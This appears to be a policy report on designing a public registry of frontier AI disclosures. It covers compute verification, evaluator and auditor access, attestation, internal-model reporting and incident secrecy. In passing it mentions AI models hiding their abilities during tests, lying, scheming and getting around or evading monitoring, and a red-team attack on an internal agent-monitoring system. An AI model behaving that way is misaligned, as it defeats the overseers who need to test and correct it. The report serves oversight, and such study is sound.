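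Erben and colleagues think this would be technically feasible, because cloud companies already collect much of the data. But they describe a proposal and report no trial with a real regulator. Independent researchers have begun to test whether hardware signals can reveal the size of a training job, though one experiment used a workstation with just two old Nvidia chips.

Alder could still under-report by splitting the work between providers and declaring only one of them. It could also report its rented chips accurately but leave out work done on its own chips. Some developers, such as Google, own the cloud company too, so the record wouldn't be independent. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which would be a further problem for a European regulator. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of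 compliance. A registry could easily adopt this by accepting a signed statement directly from the provider.

Chip purchases limit how much compute a company could have used for training. A developer running 5,000 chips of the kind Alder used at 35 per cent utilisation all year would do about 0.55×10^26 operations, too few to reach New York's threshold. A registry could use purchase figures to rule out small companies quickly, provided they don't also rent chips.

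For large companies, the ceiling is too high to be much help. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 chips in late 2025. A million chips at 35 per cent utilisation could do the work of about 37 Alder-3 runs in a year. According to Epoch AI, the top developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a company could also rent plenty of chips from others.

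Only the largest training runs would be hard to hide among a company's other work. An Epoch researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips. A company could hardly divert that many from its customers and researchers for months without many people noticing.

Electricity use gives similar evidence. Epoch estimates a cluster's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power of each, then by 1.82 for other server equipment and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. If Alder's chips drew 700 watts each, as H100s do, its cluster would need up to 138 megawatts. At that level, it would use about 327 gigawatt-hours over 99 days.

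Epoch uses this formula to estimate power from a known number of chips. A regulator would have to work backwards from the electricity bill and then assume a utilisation, so the result would be at least as uncertain as one from the hardware method. The bill also covers everything at the site, so the regulator couldn't use it to disprove a claim by Alder that a third of the electricity had gone to answering customers' questions.

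### Inspections and proof from the chips

An inspector could visit the data centre, count the chips and compare Alder's logs with its compute figures. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes audits of the largest data centres, and eventually inspections, modelled on international nuclear controls. Inspectors would compare what they found with regular reports on how the chips were used. Belfield expects some of the institutions to take years or decades to build.

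A log for each chip would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour, so they recommend filing averages for the whole run instead. Averages are easier to read but also easier to falsify. An inspector who arrived after training would depend on Alder's own records, and Alder could have labelled part of the run as research or done part of the training at an undeclared site.

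Training compute figures would be harder to falsify if chips kept their own records. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Shavit in which each chip logs its activity, regulators regularly inspect the logs, and somebody tracks every chip from the factory so that none goes missing. They wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology wasn't available yet, and that the full system would need cooperation between governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers worldwide.

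Belfield describes a simpler test based on the same work. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random, and a chip that doesn't solve it in time may be busy with a secret training run. If a tenth of the chips a developer had declared idle were secretly busy, an auditor who sent 50 puzzles would find at least one of them 99.5 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred were busy, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent.

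But the puzzle shows only whether a chip is in use, not whether it is being used for training or to serve customers. A developer could therefore claim that chips were serving customers while training on them. The auditor also can't test chips they don't know about, so Belfield proposes a register of advanced chips, each with its own number.

Cryptography could also connect the compute figure to the model. During training, Alder could save a copy of the weights every hour and immediately file the content hash of each copy. An auditor would later pick an hour at random, start from the saved copy, repeat the declared training and check whether this produces the next copy. For Alder-3, repeating one hour would take 1,000 chips about four days. If Alder had left out a third of the training steps throughout, a single repeat would probably show it.

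The two results would rarely match exactly, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, so the auditor would have to allow small differences. Alder could exploit that allowance or concentrate the missing steps in an hour the auditor was unlikely to pick. It could also leave out the compute it had used to generate synthetic data, since that work happens before training and leaves no gap between the saved weights.

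A registry opening in 2027 should therefore rely on recalculation and signed statements from cloud companies, and use inspections only when the two conflict. It shouldn't promise readers hardware proof until someone has shown that such proof works on a full-size training run.

### Which figures to make public

Developers could safely publish the total, rounded to two digits, along with its margin of error and the counting rule. Alder would give 3.0×10^26 operations, plus or minus 5 per cent, counted under the EU's rules. A competitor could work out roughly how much Alder spent, but not how it built the model, because many combinations of parameters and tokens produce the same total.

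A registry could accidentally reveal a developer's secrets by publishing several inputs, even if it published each one separately. If Alder gave its total and its 50 trillion tokens, anyone could use the first formula to work out that the model had a trillion active parameters. If it gave the total, the number of chips and the number of days, a rival could calculate its 35 per cent utilisation and see how efficient its engineers were.

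| Figure | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total, margin of error and counting rule | Everyone | Shows the scale of training without revealing the design |
| Base model and teacher model identifiers | Everyone | Show which models share compute or learned from others |
| Parameters and tokens | Regulator or auditor | Reveal the model's design |
| Chips, days and utilisation | Regulator or auditor | Reveal the developer's efficiency |
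| Amounts for synthetic data and reinforcement learning | Regulator or auditor | Reveal the training method |
| Cloud contracts, electricity bills and chip logs | Auditor, when needed | May contain other companies' secrets or details that would help an attacker |

Some developers will object even to publishing the total, and the European Commission promises to protect trade secrets in the information it collects. A registry could let these developers report broad bands instead, such as 1×10^26 to 3×10^26 and 3×10^26 to 10×10^26. Bands would still show which models were the largest, but they could not be used to add up compute, and Alder-3 would fall exactly on a boundary.

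Alder can't put the confidential inputs on its website, so it would have to deposit them in a file with a regulator or an auditor. It could still publish a hash of the file and a secret random number combined. If a dispute arose three years later, the auditor could use the hash to confirm that Alder hadn't changed the inputs since filing them.

The public entry should also state how far anyone has checked the training compute total. At first, the usual label would be "developer's own figure". "Recalculated from confidential inputs" would mean that the arithmetic was correct, and "consistent with cloud records" would mean that another company's evidence supported the total. Without these labels, readers might give a developer's unchecked figure the same weight as one that an auditor had checked.

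## Checking safety claims

A registry can show that a report came from Alder, covers Alder-3 and hasn't changed since March 2027, but the report can still be wrong or mislead readers by leaving out results. For example, Alder might run five tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons and publish only the three with reassuring results.

### What an outsider would need

The claims in a system card vary greatly in how easily an outsider can check them. The table sorts some that Alder might make.

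| Claim in Alder's report | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Alder-3 answers 91 per cent of a public science test correctly | Anyone | A paid account and the test |
| Alder-3 refuses 98 per cent of a published list of dangerous requests | Anyone, if Alder doesn't block the account | A paid account and the list |
| Without its safeguards, Alder-3 gives novices little help with pathogens | An evaluator with special access | A version with the safeguards off |
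| Alder-3 doesn't hide its abilities during tests | An evaluator with special access | The model's internal activity as well as its answers |
| Alder ran every test on the final version | Someone with internal records | Dated logs of all test runs |
| Alder's safety committee approved the release | Someone with internal records | Minutes, or interviews with staff |

The claims most relevant to catastrophic risk are mostly in the lower rows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of detail a developer could give evaluators about its own tests. At the lowest level, the developer only makes assertions about the tests. The next level adds the method, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the highest adds the full internal reports and transcripts.

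Sample sizes matter because two honest testers rarely get the same score. Suppose Alder reports that Alder-3 completed 10 per cent of 200 hacking tasks, and an evaluator finds that it completed 14 per cent of 200 similar tasks. If the true rate were the same for both, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model the auditors could see. One task was to detect lies by four large open models. Seeing one layer of a model's internal activity was crucial, but deeper access added little. An evaluator could therefore ask Alder for the activity of one layer and leave the rest confidential, though the auditors did less well on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on.

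Even a result that anyone can reproduce may not support the developer's conclusion. Researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users, for relying on anecdotes and having no control conditions. A registry should therefore record that an outsider got the same result without implying that the model is safe.

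### How well reports match practice

Nobody appears to have checked the claims in a large sample of system cards one by one. The evidence is mainly counts of missing information, plus a few disputes about particular models.

The largest count, by SemiAnalysis, found safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese model releases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compared a much smaller group of leading models and had to estimate 13 of its 70 basic values. For ASR-100, which normally means the share of attacks that succeed within a hundred attempts, it had a reported figure for Claude Opus 4.5 but estimated those for GPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Kimi K2 and Phi-4. Its sample wasn't random, and a missing number doesn't mean that the developer never ran the test.

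Outside evaluations are hard to judge from developers' reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and say little about their methods. Readers can rarely compare a developer's results with an evaluator's, because they don't know whether the two ran the same test on the same version of the model.

A score can come from a different version of a model than the one released, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. Meta gave Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, a version tuned to please human judges. The site's operator said this "did not match what we expect from model providers", according to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis” in the field*. Researchers from Cohere and several universities claimed that Meta had privately tested 27 versions beforehand. The operator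 disputed parts of their paper and denied treating anyone unfairly.

Private testing can inflate a score even if nobody swaps the model. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, but a developer could also run safety tests on many versions and publish the one that happened to refuse most often.

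### The first dispute under California's law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Nobody seems to have systematically reviewed whether developers have complied since January 2026, but one dispute is well documented.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that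 GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, though it admitted it had no definitive test.

The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

A registry could have shown the framework and the system card together, with their dates, but both sides had already read both documents. To settle the dispute, someone with authority would have to decide what the framework meant and then look at OpenAI's test records.

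Vague safety frameworks make disputes over compliance likely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies and found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the first dispute fits its description. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more sympathetic, calling SB 53 a critical first step, but it also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers' claims.

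### A signed statement from an evaluator

The quickest improvement would be to let outside evaluators add statements to a registry entry. An evaluator would publish its statement on its own website, sign it with its own key and give the registry the address. Alder could reply but couldn't remove it. The statement should cover:

- the model, version and configuration tested, and the dates
- the access the evaluator had, and any that Alder refused
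- the number of tests, including any the evaluator left out of the results
- who paid, and whether Alder could edit or block the text.

The outside inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows why readers need these details. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said their main conclusions stood. The inquiry was still useful, but a reader told only that the incident was "independently investigated" would expect far more.

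Developers and evaluators are still negotiating these terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it asks only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

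A registry should also let evaluators record that a developer turned them down. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A reader comparing two entries would want to know about a refusal, even though it isn't evidence that a model is dangerous.

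### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. SB 315 requires them to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have no such rule. MS Law Group, writing before the governor signed the bill, says auditors must assess whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The developer must publish a summary of the audit, so a registry could link that summary to the framework the developer was audited against.

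The audit checks whether Alder kept its own promises. If the framework says that Alder will test whether a model gives help with nerve agents before every release, the auditor can look for the dated results. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has little to test, so Alder could pass more easily with a weak framework than with a demanding one. The registry should therefore label the result "followed its framework" and avoid words like "safe". The audits will also come late for some models. Alder-3 came out in March 2027, so customers would have used it for ten months before the audit duty began.

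California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the main rules. Auditors must register before carrying out a "covered" audit. Each auditor gets a unique number and must give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

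The register may not apply to frontier models at first. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's 2025 version defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires. If the final law kept that definition, a voluntary audit of Alder-3 wouldn't count, and SB 53 doesn't require an audit. But an AI registry could still identify auditors by their numbers in the register, letting readers find every report by the same firm and see whether California had removed that firm.

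### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor (Latham & Watkins, 2026). An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and a reputation for leniency may attract clients. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who carries out their voluntary reviews.

Letting a developer choose its auditor can affect the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a borderline developer has a 30 per cent chance of passing with any one firm. If it could get preliminary opinions from five firms before hiring one, and they judged independently, it would have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one that would pass it.

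AB 1405 forbids auditors from taking on a client if a financial or employment tie could reasonably impair their independence. They also can't seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from accepting a job with the client for twelve months after the audit, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention that. A developer can still choose a lenient firm under these rules.

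A regulator could instead assign an auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor from a levy on developers. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, since it charges developers fees to fund the running of its law, according to The X Radio. Finding enough qualified people is harder. Most evaluators are small non-profits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). To protect trade secrets, developers have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would leave a regulator with very few auditors to choose from.

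Until a state assigns auditors, the registry should show who chose and paid each auditor, and how many years the developer has used the same firm.

### Fines, whistleblowers and unredacted reports

California's fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply to materially false statements, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are 0.05 and 0.15 per cent of Alder's annual revenue of $2 billion. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors might cost the company more.

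A fine of any size deters lying only if somebody can prove the lie. The registry's archive provides part of that proof by recording exactly what Alder claimed and when, but evidence that the claim was false would usually have to come from inside the company.

An engineer at Alder might know that the company had dropped two alarming tests from its report. California's law gives some whistleblowers a right to sue, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Illinois requires confidential channels for employees' concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

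Employees may still hesitate to report concerns. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A registry shouldn't collect tips itself, since it would need lawyers and secure systems to protect the people who sent them, but it could link to the attorney general's channel from every entry.

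Officials could also read information withheld from the public. The state laws require developers to keep redacted information for five years, so an investigator could later compare the full report with the published one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending safety test results to governments, other developers and independent experts, but details of training only to governments. A registry could note the date an official read the unredacted report, without revealing its contents.

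A note that officials have checked a safety claim is of little use if nobody knows what they looked for. The White House doesn't plan to publish its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If a developer announced that its model had passed, readers wouldn't know what the evaluation covered.

### Connecting the report to the model in use

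Even an accurate report may describe a different model from the one customers use. Customers send requests to Alder's servers and can't see which weights produce the answers. An auditor could hash the weights on those servers and compare the result with the hash that Alder filed alongside the model's identifier, but a match would prove only that the servers held the registered weights when the auditor checked.

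Hardware attestation could do this without an inspector. Some chips contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed and that the chip's owner can't extract. An attested safety test would work like this:

1. Alder loads the model, and the evaluator loads the test, into a sealed part of the machine that neither can read.
2. The hardware computes a hash of each.
3. The model takes the test inside the sealed part.
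4. The chip signs a statement containing the two hashes and the score.
5. The registry checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and the model's hash against the one that Alder filed.

Alder wouldn't have to reveal the weights, or the evaluator the questions. The basic parts exist. Nvidia has built attestation into its data-centre chips since the H100, and Apple uses a related method for some of its AI services. A customer's device sends data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. Researchers have run tests on small open models in sealed hardware, but no leading developer appears to publish attested safety results for a frontier model.

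Readers of an attested score would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken sealed hardware before. Alder could also run the test twenty times and publish the best result, unless the registry required it to log each run before starting it. The score covers only one test session, so customers' devices would need to check the servers continuously to confirm that customers were getting the tested model.

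The largest gap is that customers use more than the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, share weights but have different safeguards. Alder could pass a test with strict filters and loosen them the next day, and the hash would still match. Alder could instead hash the weights together with the filters and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), but then, after correcting one word of the prompt, the hash would no longer match the tested one.

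Separate hashes for the weights, the prompt and the safeguards would be more practical. If Alder changed a filter, the entry would show that the weights and prompt still matched the tested version and that the filter didn't. Someone would then have to judge whether the change was serious enough to justify repeating the tests.

Without hardware, outsiders would have to detect a substitution from the model's behaviour. Goyal and colleagues tested a version of this problem on 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Their automated auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different query. The auditor's success depended on access to the model's inner layers. Large language models may behave differently, but the result suggests that customers, who see only answers, would often miss a substitution.

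### Models that never leave the company

Developers use their newest models internally to write code, generate training data and run experiments, sometimes for months before they have to publish a transparency report. Until then, there may be no report for the public to read or for a registry to index.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the advocacy group Encode and the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model seemed to meet OpenAI's own "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which its framework requires safeguards before development continues. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident because the law's definition of a critical safety incident largely covers deaths, injuries and dangerous behaviour outside an evaluation.

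OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models while developers train and evaluate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the head of an AI control company who thinks the rule may be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the monitoring.

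New York and California already receive regular summaries of risk from internal use. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what developers should disclose about these models. They propose four groups of facts:

- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to public ones, its scores on tests of AI research, and its share of the computing used to run models internally.
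- **Usage:** the tasks it does, how long it works without a person steering it, and how much of its work on training systems an expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the developer monitors the model, and whether anyone has tried to defeat the monitoring.
- **Governance:** who can use it, which uses the developer forbids, and what happens if it behaves worryingly.

The test scores would be due after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They worry that a full public account could reveal research plans, push rivals to speed up, or help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the safeguards.

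Outsiders can check some safety claims if the developer gives them access. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Without such access, a developer could understate the risks without being challenged.

A registry could still hold a short entry for each internal model. Suppose Alder's staff begin using Alder-4. Alder would give the model the identifier D017-006 and include that identifier in its quarterly summary to New York. After 90 days, the registry would publish the identifier, the date internal use began and the words "no public report; summary filed with the state". Readers would learn that the model existed and could later see how long Alder had used it before releasing a report.

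If Alder left the model out, readers could not notice, because nobody outside the company would know the model existed. New York's officials could compare the summaries with the registry's entries, but they too would miss a model left out of both. To find it, an auditor would have to check which models Alder's staff were running.

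## Who holds, controls and pays for the data

A registry that covered internal models such as Alder-4 would have to handle both the public reports on Alder's own website and the quarterly risk summaries Alder sends to New York's DIGIT office. Whoever hosts a file gains some control over who can publish, correct or remove it, and who can let others reuse it.

| Power | Developer hosts, registry only links | Developer hosts, registry keeps copies | Central deposit |
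|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Developer | Developer | Developer submits; the registry releases |
| Correct | Developer, without trace | Developer, but the old version stays visible | Developer sends a new version |
| Remove | Developer | Developer removes the original; the registry decides about its copy | The registry |
| Permit reuse | Developer | Developer, through a licence to the registry | The law or the registry's terms |

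Alder normally owns the copyright in its reports. The RAISE Act requires Alder to publish them but doesn't give anyone else permission to republish them. Anyone can repeat the compute figure, because copyright doesn't protect facts, but a registry that serves full copies would face less legal risk if it had a licence. IATI asks its publishers to attach an open licence to their data. An AI registry could ask developers to do the same whenever they register a report. The licence would also let somebody else take over the collection if the registry closed.

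### The case for leaving files with developers

IATI's founders wanted to keep central costs low, and their design also leaves donors responsible for their own figures. That responsibility is more important in AI, where a false statement can lead to a fine. If DIGIT's staff made a mistake retyping Alder's compute figure, Alder could blame the state.

Protecting trade secrets is a less clear argument for self-hosting. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to protect them by having developers give the information to a government office with a duty of confidentiality. New York lets developers keep to themselves whatever they redact from their public documents, which protects trade secrets from a leak at the regulator but also means the regulator doesn't see them.

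A central registry can also give one regulator a lot of power. Hadfield and colleagues propose punishing deceptive disclosures by removing the model from the register, and making it illegal to use an unregistered model. An official who removed an entry could therefore take a product off the market. New York has a milder version, in which large developers need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. In a registry of links with no legal force, removing Alder's entry would only make its report harder to find.

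### The case for a public body

Hadfield and colleagues also make a democratic argument for government registration. In 2023 only the companies knew how large their models were and how they had trained them. They thought it illegitimate that only executives who answer to shareholders had this knowledge. Officials with their own records could enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and would build up expertise for later rules. Their argument supports government access, but the public might still see very little.

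Because the SEC's EDGAR holds company filings centrally, every investor can read the same filing for free, and a company can't withdraw it by changing its own website. New York's legislature also wanted more equal disclosure. According to the RAISE Act's findings on the New York State Senate website, major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all gave consistent and sufficient information. The legislature made publication compulsory but left the files on the developers' websites.

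Central deposit also gives investigators evidence that the company can't alter. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, summarised by Mondaq, would have required large developers to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols. The final Act only requires developers to keep the redacted passages, so the attorney general would probably need a subpoena to read them.

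The state's new research centre at Binghamton University has a similar problem because it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The Act allows DIGIT to share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies, but doesn't require it to. A centre at a state university might qualify as one of those bodies.

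The case for deposit is better for confidential documents than for public reports, because outsiders can't archive something they have never seen.

### Redactions that someone can check later

One report can have both public and confidential parts. The RAISE Act normally requires a developer to explain its redactions, but it doesn't require anyone to approve them in advance.

Suppose Alder hides two passages in its report on Alder-3. It might explain them like this:

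- Page 52, eleven lines: names of the pathogens in a laboratory test. Reason: public safety.
- Page 71, one table: the cost of running each safety filter. Reason: trade secret.

Readers would then know the size and subject of each gap. The registry could copy the explanations into Alder's entry, so that people could see which developers hide test results most often. It should also check that the hidden text has been deleted before it archives the file, because people sometimes cover words in a PDF with a black box and leave the text underneath, where the harvester would copy it.

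Alder could also let investigators check later that it hasn't changed the hidden passages:

1. Alder adds a long random number to each passage and computes a separate content hash for each.
2. It prints the two hashes in the public report and keeps the passages and the numbers.
3. In 2030, the attorney general obtains the passage from page 52 and its number, and computes the hash again.
4. If the result matches the printed hash, the passage is the one that Alder hid in 2027.

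Separate hashes would let Alder show the attorney general page 52 without revealing page 71. Without them, Alder could rewrite a passage before handing it over, and the attorney general might never know. Alder has to keep the text for only five years, so by April 2032 there might be a hash but no text to compare it with. An auditor could hold a sealed copy for longer.

A registry could give different groups access to different parts of the record:

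| Who | What they could read |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The public report, the reasons for redactions and the hashes |
| Approved researchers | Detailed test methods and results, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Other government bodies | Incident reports and risk summaries that DIGIT sends them |
| Authorised DIGIT staff | All incident reports and risk summaries |
| Alder, and auditors it admits | The hidden passages |

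The Act does not create a level of access for researchers. It requires DIGIT to take reasonable precautions so that only authorised staff can read reports about internal use, and to consider sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general.

### Incident reports that the public can't request

New York exempts incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from its public-records law. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) briefly criticizes this arrangement, in which the state will learn about disasters but keep the reports from the public. Because of the secrecy, customers won't know which developer had an incident, and journalists can't check whether DIGIT did anything about it.

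The Act gives no reason for the exemption. Its rules on DIGIT's annual report suggest one, because they forbid DIGIT from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's legislature explained a similar exemption in SB 53, saying that the exempt reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

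The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold technical details until the developer has fixed the problem. If Alder reported that Alder-3 had found a way around its monitoring, publishing the method that week could help other people use it. The risk is a weaker reason to withhold the whole report permanently, because New York's public-records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's life or safety. DIGIT could have judged each request separately under that law. New York's developers also have to report, and large ones face fines if they don't, which weakens another possible defence of secrecy, that companies are more candid in private.

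The annual report will be a poor substitute. If Alder had an incident in January 2027, the public would wait about a year for even an anonymised total, which would be one if there were no other incidents that year.

The exemption may also have a drafting gap. It covers reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422, so someone could request a summary on that basis. A court would probably refuse the request, since section 1422 requires DIGIT to set up a confidential way to submit the summaries.

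The registry could publish less at first and more later. When Alder reported an incident, DIGIT could post an incident number, the date and the words "under review". Once the problem was fixed, Alder could publish a short account under its own name, and the registry could link to it from the entry for Alder-3. DIGIT may not need new legislation for this, because the Act lets it consider further publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident.

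### A central store as a target

Hadfield and colleagues wanted their registry to be highly secure because hackers would try to steal developers' disclosures. Hackers have already stolen unpublished files from EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings. In January 2019, the SEC alleged that they had got past EDGAR's login controls and copied the files between May and October 2016. These were test filings, which companies send to check that EDGAR will process a document properly, and some contained real quarterly results. According to the SEC, traders used the stolen files before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

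In one case prosecutors described, a company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 p.m. and the hackers had it six minutes later. A trader then bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before the company announced its results at 4.02 p.m.

The companies had put real results in a part of EDGAR meant for tests. DIGIT should tell developers to use invented reports when they try out its portal, and should delete test files promptly. It should also collect only what it needs. Hadfield and colleagues would have left the models and training data with the developers, so a thief couldn't have stolen a model from their registry. A thief who broke into DIGIT's files might still learn where a developer's monitoring was weak.

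Leaving confidential files with developers spreads the risk of theft without removing it. If each of thirty developers had a 2 per cent chance of a break-in every year, independently of the others, there would be about a 45 per cent chance each year that at least one had its files stolen. A central store with the same 2 per cent chance would be broken into much less often, but the thief would get all thirty developers' files. On average, each arrangement would expose 0.6 developers a year. But developers normally keep their own copies after filing, so a central store adds a second target and roughly doubles each developer's risk.

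### Who pays for the registry

IATI's members pay for most of its work through annual contributions and elect a small board to oversee it. A group led by the UN Development Programme took over the secretariat in 2013. Organisations can publish data without joining or paying, so a fairly small number of members support a service that everyone can use, and any member can stop paying.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to share the cost of running the law, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state without paying. DIGIT, part of the New York Department of Financial Services, can demand overdue payments after notice and a hearing. Start-ups pay nothing, although DIGIT will also handle their incident reports. The department is usually funded this way. It says that charges on the companies it regulates cover all its costs and that it gets no money from the state's General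 Fund.

The shares are "pro rata", but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. Suppose DIGIT costs $6 million a year and there are ten large developers. If they paid equal shares, Alder would owe $600,000. If they paid in proportion to revenue, and the ten had combined revenues of $800 billion, Alder would owe $15,000 on its revenue of $2 billion.

The billing might work as it does for the department's licensees in another industry. According to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, each licensee gets four quarterly bills based on the expected annual cost, and a fifth that adjusts for the department's actual spending. With equal shares, Alder would pay $150,000 a quarter. If DIGIT spent $5.4 million, the final adjustment would be $60,000 in Alder's favour.

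DIGIT's costs may be low at first. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire on 21 September, seven weeks before the portal opened. The Binghamton centre is funded separately, starting with $55 million in donations and capital, according to Infobae.

The charge is probably the better model for a registry of AI developers. It would provide a steady income, and a company that disliked what the registry published couldn't cut its payment. But the Act allows DIGIT to recover only the costs of administering its obligations, which include publishing a list of large developers but not harvesting and archiving their reports. DIGIT should therefore adopt a rule that makes archiving one of its obligations before it charges for that work.

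If a registry that links to reports on developers' own sites ran out of money and closed, a volunteer could list 300 reports again in a few days. If the registry had stored the reports centrally, the volunteer would first have to find someone with copies.

Self-hosted documents can become unavailable when their publisher loses support. The Trump administration froze American foreign aid in January 2025, and the website of the US aid agency, USAID, went offline at the start of February. Readers could no longer reach documents that were available only there. An AI company's self-hosted reports could disappear in the same way if the company went bankrupt.

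### One filing for several governments

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the California and New York laws had converged enough that developers did not yet face the heavy extra burden predicted by supporters of a single federal rule. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds similar priorities abroad and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but warns that governments still disagree on definitions and scope. These disagreements matter more for a shared filing than for a shared web page, because a reader can cope with an extra paragraph about California, but software that processes filings must be programmed to account for any difference in how California and New York define "incident".

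A shared format would need at least the following:

- a core set of fields with the same meaning everywhere, and separate fields for local requirements
- common identifiers for developers, models and incidents
- the time the developer learned of an incident, with a time zone, because deadlines may run from then
- a label on each field showing who may read it.

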